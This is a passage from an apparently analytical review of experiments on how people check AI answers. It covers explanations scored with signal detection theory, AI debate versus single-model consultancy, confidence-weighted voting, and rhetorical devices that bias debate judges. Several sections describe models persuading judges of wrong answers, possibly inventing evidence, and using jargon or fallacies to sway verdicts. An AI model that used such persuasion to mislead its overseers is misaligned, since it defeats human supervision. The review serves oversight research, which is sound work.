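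The same model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations, which differ mainly in that the two-sided ones include objections. Adding objections raised d' by only 0.10 but moved the criterion by 0.23, so they seem mostly to have made people more reluctant to approve. The paper's sample explanation suggests why. The model's answer to the integral was right, and the objections list possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without finding any in the solution. A model can write objections like these about any answer, so they will put readers off right answers as well as wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sensibly judges the practice of giving people reasons why an AI might be wrong by whether it reduces over-reliance without an equal increase in under-reliance.

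### How much 25 people per condition can show

Each condition has only about 100 verdicts on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. The two-sided explanation's advantage in d' over the answer alone is 0.38, with a rough 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.89, so the data don't firmly establish that it improves discrimination, let alone that nothing else does. They also don't firmly establish that the trace and the two-sided explanation are similar. The difference is 0.04, give or take 0.51, and the gap between their criteria could also be due to chance. These intervals treat all verdicts as independent, but each person gave eight, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

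In Palod and colleagues' regressions, the odds of a correct verdict were 28% lower with the answer only than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), and the odds of approving a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). These are two of 15 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that many. In the paper's simple comparison, the estimated gain in accuracy from the two-sided explanation is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression's narrower interval is odd, because the regression allows for differences between participants, which normally widens the interval when each person sees only one condition.

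Calculating d' for each participant would show how much people vary, but four right and four wrong answers are too few. Someone who approves all four right answers has a recall of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes the same measures for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction of adding one half to the number approved and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction would strongly affect the result. Pooling everyone's verdicts, as in the table above, avoids this problem but tends to understate d' if some people approve much more readily than others.

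### If the model were right nine times in ten

The model was right on half the problems by design, but most models that people use are right more often than that, at least on ordinary questions. If readers kept the same recall H and false positive rate F while the model was right a share p of the time, false trust would be

F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp].

| | False trust at 50% | False trust at 90% | Accuracy of verdicts at 90% |
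|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 9.1% | 59% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 7.4% | 72% |
| Summary | 43.6% | 7.9% | 64% |
| One-sided | 43.9% | 8.0% | 71% |
| Two-sided | 40.9% | 7.1% | 66% |

The gap in false trust between the best and worst conditions shrinks from 6.4 points to about 2. Accuracy is 2 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one when the model is right half the time, but 5 points lower when the model is right 90% of the time, because the two-sided explanation makes readers more cautious and they reject more right answers than wrong ones.

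None of these readers would do as well as someone who approves everything, who would have false trust of 10% and accuracy of 90%. Signal detection theory has a formula for the best criterion. If c is the criterion, the ideal value of c × d' is the natural logarithm of

(share wrong / share right) × (cost of approving a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one).

When right and wrong answers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion (c) is 0. All five groups were below 0, so they approved answers more readily than the bonus justified. If 90% of answers were right and the mistakes were still equally bad, a reader with the two-sided group's d' of 0.54 should have a criterion of about −4.1, which in practice means approving everything. Such a reader spots errors too poorly for their judgment to be worth using unless approving a wrong answer is much worse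 than rejecting a right one. If it were nine times as bad, the best criterion would return to 0.

People seem to become readier to approve when a model is more accurate only if they find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. With feedback after each conversation, the consistently right model later persuaded people 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. So it is reasonable to hold people's readiness constant in the table only if they never learn which answers were right.

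### Familiarity, confidence and rated helpfulness

Despite the selection of participants, some said they knew the answers to some problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy of their verdicts, then false trust.

| | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
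| Summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. The two-sided explanation did best among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among those who could not, the readers the study is mainly about, the trace did slightly better on both measures, and the one-sided explanation left them close to guessing. But these are small subgroups of small groups. For instance, 8 correct verdicts out of 13 would give the 61.5% in the first column.

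Participants also rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7, but Palod and colleagues report no results by confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how explanations affect confidence. In that study, 27 people solved visual puzzles and gave their answer and confidence at three points. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the model's answer, while confidence barely moved (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy (48.8%).

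Ratings of helpfulness are an even less reliable guide. Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterward, but for only 56.5% of the traces, the only text the answering model had produced while working on the answer. When people rated a trace helpful, they had approved most answers, right or wrong (55 of 62 right ones and 43 of 51 wrong ones). The two-sided explanations did better. Among those rated helpful, people had approved 53 of 73 right answers and 30 of 66 wrong ones. However, people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to credit the reasoning behind it, so the rating may partly repeat the verdict.

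### When readers have something to check against

Other experiments that count right and wrong answers separately suggest that explanations help more when readers can compare them with something. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to difficult factual questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

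| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first two values of d' are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. The explanation mainly made people more willing to agree. Sources raised d' by about half a unit and hardly changed the criterion, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came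 with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

Cohen and colleagues found the clearest benefit from explanations on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model answered 60% of them correctly. When people saw only the model's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong ones with the correct answer. When they also saw the model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, higher than the model's 60%. Each condition had only 20 people, but the difference is large. On the visual puzzles, a separate group who saw explanations corrected only 16.2% of the model's errors. A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to test each step of an argument about it, whereas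 a verbal explanation of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture.

Explanations help much less when the facts on the page don't settle the answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student passed a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold, given a short profile and a prediction from GPT-4o. Explanations made people follow the model more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not change significantly. People saw the correct result after every decision, but this feedback alone did not teach them which explanations to believe.

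The type of flaw also affects whether readers catch it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one chain of reasoning each about whether an action was morally acceptable, and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 15.5% of sound chains, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, which they could check against the picture and text of the scenario. They reported one in only 39.4% of chains that were missing a necessary step. Readers who can't solve a problem have difficulty noticing that something is missing, so they may be less likely to catch a one-sided explanation that leaves out an inconvenient step than one that contradicts itself.

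*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to earlier experiments on AI advice in areas such as skin cancer and fake videos. Across 16 conditions with explanations, there was no consistent change in d' or the criterion. In ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d' of about 0.43, similar to the explanation groups in Palod and colleagues' study, but a criterion of about +0.63, which means people were too reluctant to accept the AI's answer. The exam readers had the opposite bias, but most of them had no answer of their own to defend, whereas everyone counted in these figures had already reached a different answer from the AI's.

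## Judgements and confidence before and after a debate

The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested listed objections that nobody answered, and readers mostly reacted by approving less. In a debate, each side can reply to the other, so a judge can see which objections hold up. In several debate experiments, the judge also answers the same question twice. They read a question with two possible answers, pick one and rate their confidence. They then read a debate or consult a single model, and pick an answer and rate their confidence again.

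### What the first verdict adds

A single verdict after a debate can't show whether a judge learned the right answer from the debate or already knew it. Judges who give a verdict both before and after can stay right, stay wrong, switch from wrong to right, or switch from right to wrong. The table shows these four outcomes for two invented panels of 100 judges.

| Before → after | Panel A | Panel B |
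|---|---|---|
| Right → right (kept) | 50 | 25 |
| Right → wrong (lost) | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong → right (corrected) | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong → wrong (stayed wrong) | 40 | 15 |

Both panels go from 50% right to 60%, so a researcher who recorded only the final verdicts would see no difference between them. But the debate in panel A corrected ten people and misled nobody, while the debate in panel B changed 60 people's minds, correcting 35 and misleading 25.

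The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers lost. To check whether the change could be luck, researchers usually use McNemar's test, which compares the split only among people who switched answers with what coin tosses would produce. A split of 10 to 0 would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002), but a split of 35 to 25 would not (p = 0.25), although the gain is ten in both cases.

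Asking people for their answer before a debate has drawbacks. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. People also change their answers for no particular reason. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having a group answer twice with no debate in between, but neither of the two main before-and-after studies described below had such a group.

### Earlier debate experiments

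Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In the first tests with human judges, reading arguments did not help them answer more accurately. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one human-written argument for the right answer to a question about a story and one for a wrong answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added counter-arguments. Judges could look at the story for up to five minutes, and they answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with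 both rounds, a difference that could easily be chance. When the payments made it worth answering at 60% certainty, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong. This difference disappeared when the payments required 75% certainty.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the science-fiction story being debated. The judges saw their arguments and short quotations that software had matched to the text. When the debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. The judges stated probabilities before, during and after each session, but the first ones were uninformative. In 91% of debates they were between 45% and 55%, because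 the judges hadn't read the story.

Khan and colleagues hid the story in the same way and used more persuasive models. For each turn, a debater produced 16 candidate arguments, and another model, which like the judge could not see the story, chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. When the researchers used a language model as the judge and varied the debaters' skill, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. They tested this less with people, but human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters.

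This is probably because the story contained better evidence for the right answer, so a debater defending it gained more from choosing its arguments well. In a consultancy, nobody brings up the evidence against a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

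### Debates about things people already have views on

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not use a hidden story. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. One claim in each pair was true. The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, so most of the results below are based on about 100 people each.

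Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". The two groups were about equal in size, and where they differed, the researchers randomly discarded responses from the larger one. Participants then chose between two specific claims. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable. Participants' specific choices matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

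The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges saw no sources or verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater was making things up.

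Converting the published percentages into people gives these results:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 34 | 23 |
| Right → wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong → right | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong → wrong | 35 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.25% → 48.75% |
| Average confidence | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the small decline after consultancy is not. The difference between the two changes is 18.8 points, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 36.

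Consultancy and debate corrected almost the same share of judges, 20% and 21%, but 22.5% of all judges gave up a right answer after a consultancy, compared with 4.3% after a debate. So the opponent mainly kept judges who were already right from changing their minds, which a single verdict after the debate would not have shown. However, the consultancy judges also questioned the model, while the debate judges only read a transcript, so the opponent was not the only difference.

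### Starting below 50%

People guessing between two answers should be right half the time. The debate judges were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate, which suggests that their beliefs steered them towards the wrong claim. The researchers intended this and wrote the false claims to be plausible, particularly to someone with the false general belief.

The gain of 16.3 points is harder to interpret because the judges started below chance, at 41.3%. If the debate had only confused them into guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. Reversing every judge's first answer would have given 58.7%, slightly better than the 57.6% reached after the debate. With 92 judges, 57.6% is also compatible with guessing, since the interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%.

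The judges abandoned only four of their 38 right answers, so they were not guessing again at random. If they had been, they would have abandoned about half, or 19. They were much more willing to drop a wrong answer than a right one.

The headline comparison leaves out participants in two other conditions, who read the same kind of debate and gave a second verdict before going on to a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% (105 people). Up to that second verdict, they had gone through the same steps as the 92, so the three groups can be combined. Of the 324 judges, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it; 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The gain is only ten points, but accuracy started close to chance and ended clearly above it, so this is a better estimate of the debates'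 effect than the 16 points in the paper's abstract.

### Judges with different prior beliefs

Among the original 92 judges, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% in the grounded group and from 20.0% to 44.4% in the erroneous group. The erroneous judges improved more, but they had more room to improve and were still wrong more often than right. Neither change is significant on its own after correction. The consultancy groups were less equal in size, with 48 grounded judges and 32 erroneous judges. The erroneous judges in consultancy started at 37.5%, so they had less room to improve than those in the debate condition.

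Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related claim. In this condition, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged another on the same topic. For instance, a debate might convince someone that airlines once flew supersonic aircraft, and that person would then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants in this condition were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the claim they had read about, and the researchers take this as a sign of transfer.

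The evidence for this is weak. The result is not significantly better than chance, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The verdicts before and after the debate are about different claims, so a change from wrong to right may mean only that the second claim was easier. A group that judged the second claim without reading a debate would have settled whether it was.

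### Confidence-weighted voting

The largest gain in the study comes from combining judges. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and calculated how each group would have voted, with no discussion among its members. Under a plain majority, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

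The weighting comes from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, a method for combining the answers of several language models. It adds up the confidence behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger sum. Suppose three judges vote like this:

| Judge | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim A | 90 |
| 2 | Claim B | 40 |
| 3 | Claim B | 45 |

Claim B wins a plain vote by two to one, but claim A wins the weighted vote by 90 to 85. If judge 2 had reported a confidence of 50, claim B would have won both. Chen and colleagues adjusted the models' stated confidence for miscalibration before adding it up, but Carro and colleagues used people's ratings unadjusted.

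In a group of three, a lone dissenter can report a confidence of at most 100, so they can outvote the other two only if at least one of them reported less than 50. Someone who is less than 50% sure of one of two answers should choose the other. But the scale in this study ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and many people evidently did not treat it as a probability. Weighting votes by confidence therefore made a difference only in groups where somebody used the low end of the scale to mean "I'm guessing".

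Under both rules, 14 more groups had the right answer after the debate than before it, a gain of 19.4 percentage points. Weighting added two groups with the right answer before the debate and two after it, so it did not make the debate more effective.

Voting explains why groups gain more than individuals. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. A rise from 46% to 59% for individuals therefore becomes a rise from 44% to 63% for groups. The 216 judges in these groups improved by 13 points individually, so voting can account for the rest of the groups' gain. Starting below 50% makes that gain look more impressive, because voting lowers the initial accuracy as well as raising the final accuracy.

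Voting helps most when individual judges are already accurate. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six judges per question and found that weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Few people care whether the claims about supersonic aircraft and black holes are true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. From 650 people they selected 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim over three rounds or one copy acted as consultant, and judges could ask questions between rounds.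 The models could cite websites, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Judges could not consult the sources and had only the models' account of them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Accuracy, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Brier score, all judges | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

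Each protocol had 448 sessions. According to the abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, and sceptics by 4.7. These figures are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Both groups gained seven points from debate relative to their own starting points. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction).

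Mainstream judges and sceptics were also about equally accurate at the start. In Carro and colleagues' study, a false general belief directly supported the false specific claim, whereas a person's opinion on where the virus came from does little to predict whether they know how well cloth masks work. The seven-point gain among sceptics therefore shows that debate can inform people who distrust official accounts, but not that it can change their strongly held beliefs.

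The mainstream judges showed the same pattern as in the other study. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of both debates and consultancies. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and this gap accounts for the whole difference in their accuracy between the two formats.

Rahman and colleagues also separate the consultancies by whether the model was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

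| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | the right answer | 74.7% of 83 |
| Right | the wrong answer | 50.7% of 140 |
| Wrong | the same wrong answer | 18.9% of 90 |
| Right | the same right answer | 10.4% of 135 |

Consultants defending the right answer were more convincing than those defending a wrong one, but the latter still talked people out of a right answer half the time. Judges gave way to an opposing consultant in 60% of sessions, which doesn't fit the paper's remark that disagreement often triggers resistance. The last two rows give some idea of how often people change their answers for other reasons. Between 10% and 19% of judges switched away from an answer the consultant was defending, either because the case for it was poor or because they were never very sure.

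The comparison between debate and consultancy has a flaw. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first and then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better group with more practice. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This problem affects debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy, but not the gain from 63.2% to 70.1%, which is measured against the same judges' first answers.

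### What a worse Brier score means for a persuaded judge

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Before reading anything, both sets of judges scored slightly worse than 0.25. They scored slightly better than 0.25 after a debate but much worse after a consultancy, although their accuracy had fallen by only 1.4 points after the consultancy.

If a judge is 60% sure that a true claim is true, the score for that verdict is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If a consultant then persuades them that the claim is false, and they are 80% sure of that, the score rises to 0.8², or 0.64. If the same argument had left them only 55% sure, the score would have been about 0.30. In general, a wrong verdict at confidence q scores 2q − 1 higher than a right verdict at the same confidence, so the penalty for switching from right to wrong grows with the judge's confidence in the new answer.

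The score can also get worse when judges don't switch answers. If a judge is wrong both times but goes from 60% to 85% sure, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.72. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both times, confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and by 9.9 after a debate. Accuracy stays the same in these cases, but the added confidence matters to anyone who relies on the judge, because a person who is wrong and hesitant may still check.

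A short calculation shows how large the effect is. If a share a of verdicts is right and every judge states the same confidence q, the Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (q − a)².

The first part depends only on accuracy and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. If every judge were equally confident, 60.0% accuracy and the score of 0.335 after the consultancies would correspond to a confidence of 91%. The consultancies therefore worsened the score as much as if everyone's confidence had risen from 78% to 91% while their accuracy slipped from 61% to 60%. For the debates, the equivalent confidence rose from 83% to 85% and accuracy from 63% to 70%. Real judges vary in how sure they are, so these figures are not their average confidence, but they make the two changes easier to grasp.

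As in the other study, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 for a choice between two answers. If some people wrote 20 to mean "I have little idea", the Brier score counts that as an 80% belief in the other answer. This probably makes all four scores somewhat unreliable, but it would not explain why one protocol improved them and the other made them worse.

### When confidence indicates correctness

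One way to use confidence is to accept only verdicts above some threshold and check the rest more closely. This worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates, where 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence and 94% of those were right. About 77% of the remaining verdicts must have been right.

Results were weaker when debaters had no text to quote from. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, and the rest were right about 56% of the time, so confidence was still somewhat informative. Judges who were less sure of their first answer seemed to gain about four points more from the debate, but this could be chance.

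High confidence is also a weaker sign of a correct verdict if the judge forms it too soon. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, barely more than the 84% for all verdicts. Judges could end a debate whenever they liked, and in a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly, they had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could reply to the other.

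In a consultancy, nobody argues against the consultant. A capable model can make a judge equally certain of either answer, so confidence tends to rise whether or not the answer is right. Carro and colleagues measured their largest increase in a single judge's confidence, 16 points, in the protocol where accuracy did not improve. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is 95% sure and wrong scores −4.3, while one who says 50% scores −1 either way. After consultancies with human experts, judges were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, so they would have scored higher by answering 50% without holding a session. A small deduction for long sessions explains only part of the low average.

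Talking to other people can also raise judges' confidence without making them more accurate. The 127 judges in Carro and colleagues' human discussion groups had read a debate before they met. During the discussion, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Researchers who have gold labels can test for this by comparing how much confidence rises among judges who end up right and judges who end up wrong. If it rises equally in both groups, the increase reflects only the argument's persuasiveness. Even where confidence tracks correctness, the same confidence level doesn't correspond to the same accuracy in every setting. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right more often than they expected, while those in Rahman and colleagues' debates were overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%. A confidence threshold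 that is safe for questions about a story with verified quotations could let through many errors on questions about COVID-19.

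## Which features of an argument bias its judges

In most debate experiments, the two sides differ in evidence, wording and length at once, so when judges pick the wrong side it is hard to tell what misled them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to isolate the effect of presentation. They had language models argue over detective stories, then gave one side a rhetorical device and left the other side's speeches unchanged.

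The stories are four short puzzles with published solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One debater accuses the culprit, a guest named Fiona, and the other accuses an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow. Each side retells the facts, accuses its suspect and then rebuts the other side's accusation. Every story has one plain debate and 16 altered ones (four devices, on either side, in two versions each), for 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate without seeing the original story, and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the culprit.

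### Separating a device's pull from correctness

A rhetorical device that helps judges find the truth can look the same as one that helps whichever side uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of judges pick the culprit after a plain debate, and 70% do after the culprit's accuser switches to legal jargon. The jargon may have made judges favor the side that used it, or it may have made them weigh the evidence more carefully. Researchers can test this by giving the jargon to the other side instead. About 70% of judges would still pick the culprit if the jargon made them more careful, but only about 50% would if it made them favor its user. Half the difference between the two results measures how much the device helps its user, and their average, compared with the plain debate, shows how it affects accuracy.

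In the actual study, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used a device, and 49.7% did when the second speaker used one. Half the gap is 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002). Accuracy was about 51% with or without devices, so the devices swayed verdicts without making judges better or worse overall at finding the culprit.

The results of the plain debates don't fit this pattern well. In those debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, a larger share than when the first speaker used a device. Compared with the plain debates, using a device raised the second speaker's share of judges by 21 points and lowered the first speaker's by 4. The 8.6 points come from a statistical model in which a device helps both speakers about equally. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance may explain the mismatch, but it is unclear whether a debater who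 speaks first gains anything from these devices.

| Device | What one side did differently | Pull in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Named one fact from its opening as the starting point and kept returning to it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 0.105 |
| Fallacy | Relied on one of seven common fallacies, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 0.201 |
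| Length | Added a second reason and the facts behind it | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 0.052 |

The four estimates are close to the pooled one, but none is statistically significant alone, even before correction for testing four devices. Only 72 to 76 people judged each device, about a quarter of those who judged an altered debate, so each interval is about twice as wide as the pooled one. Matching the pooled estimate's precision would take roughly 300 judges per device. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that the devices differ in strength (p = 0.956), so the ranking in the table is very little evidence of which devices are stronger.

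The largest estimate is the hardest to call a bias because the longer side had an extra piece of evidence, and judges aren't necessarily wrong to give weight to more evidence.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by having six language models judge each altered version. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. In a debate about a missing trophy, a jargon-filled case against an innocent suspect changed the verdicts of all five models that had been right. People took no part in the screening, so it can't have created an effect on human judges where none existed. But the 8.6-point effect comes from devices chosen because they worked on models, and jargon that a debater just happened to use would probably have a smaller effect.

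The experiment is a weaker test of debate than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues reused the opponent's speeches from the plain debate whatever the other side did, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. They did not test the obvious remedy of letting the opponent respond.

### Few judges noticed, and confidence did not help

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating, which side it came from and what kind it was. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% named the right side, and only 11% named the right kind of bias.

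People who correctly identified the biased debater had chosen that debater less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a device may help people discount it. But people were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so they may have called a debater biased because they had already decided against it. These judges were no better at identifying the biased debater (52% against 51%), and people who said they already knew the device followed it just as often.

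The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Keeping only confident verdicts worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates, but here it would have discarded most of the verdicts without improving accuracy. Confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the debater using a device (p = 0.048).

### Speaking order or story

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This 21.5-point gap is larger than the 17-point difference when a device moves from one side to the other. In the plain debates, the gap was 42.5 points. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of speaking order and report p < 0.001.

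However, they never ran the same story in both orders. The debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in debates about two of the stories and second in debates about the other two. They report accuracy by story for the 242 judges whose written reasons they analysed.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | first | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | first | 66% |
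| The leprechaun's trophy | second | 51% |
| The missing briefcase | second | 29% |

The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet accuracy differed by 22 points between them, as much as the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. Differences between stories could explain that whole gap. The p-value doesn't account for this because it was calculated as if the 369 judges were independent evidence, when only four stories bear on the question. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the culprit's accuser speak first, so even if order made no difference, the two easiest stories would be chosen one time in six.

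Other evidence about the stories' difficulty is mixed. On the website that published them, readers of the full stories voted 1,161 to 190 for the guilty suspect in the trophy story and 1,040 to 913 in the necklace story. The necklace story was therefore not easier for people who read all of it, which makes an order effect more plausible. But the judges read only the debates, and a debate can obscure the clue that reveals the culprit. The six language models chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts on the plain debates, so they did not share the human judges' preference.

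None of this affects the 8.6-point pull, because each device appeared on both sides of every story. To measure the effect of order, researchers would have to run each story in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, had a similar problem. The formatted answer had always come first in its pairs, so a preference for formatting looked the same as a preference for the first answer. The researchers fixed this by adding 50 pairs with the answers swapped and averaging the two halves. Averaging cancels an order effect overall, but the effect still influences each single verdict, which matters to a developer who trains a model on single verdicts.

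### Evidence checklists

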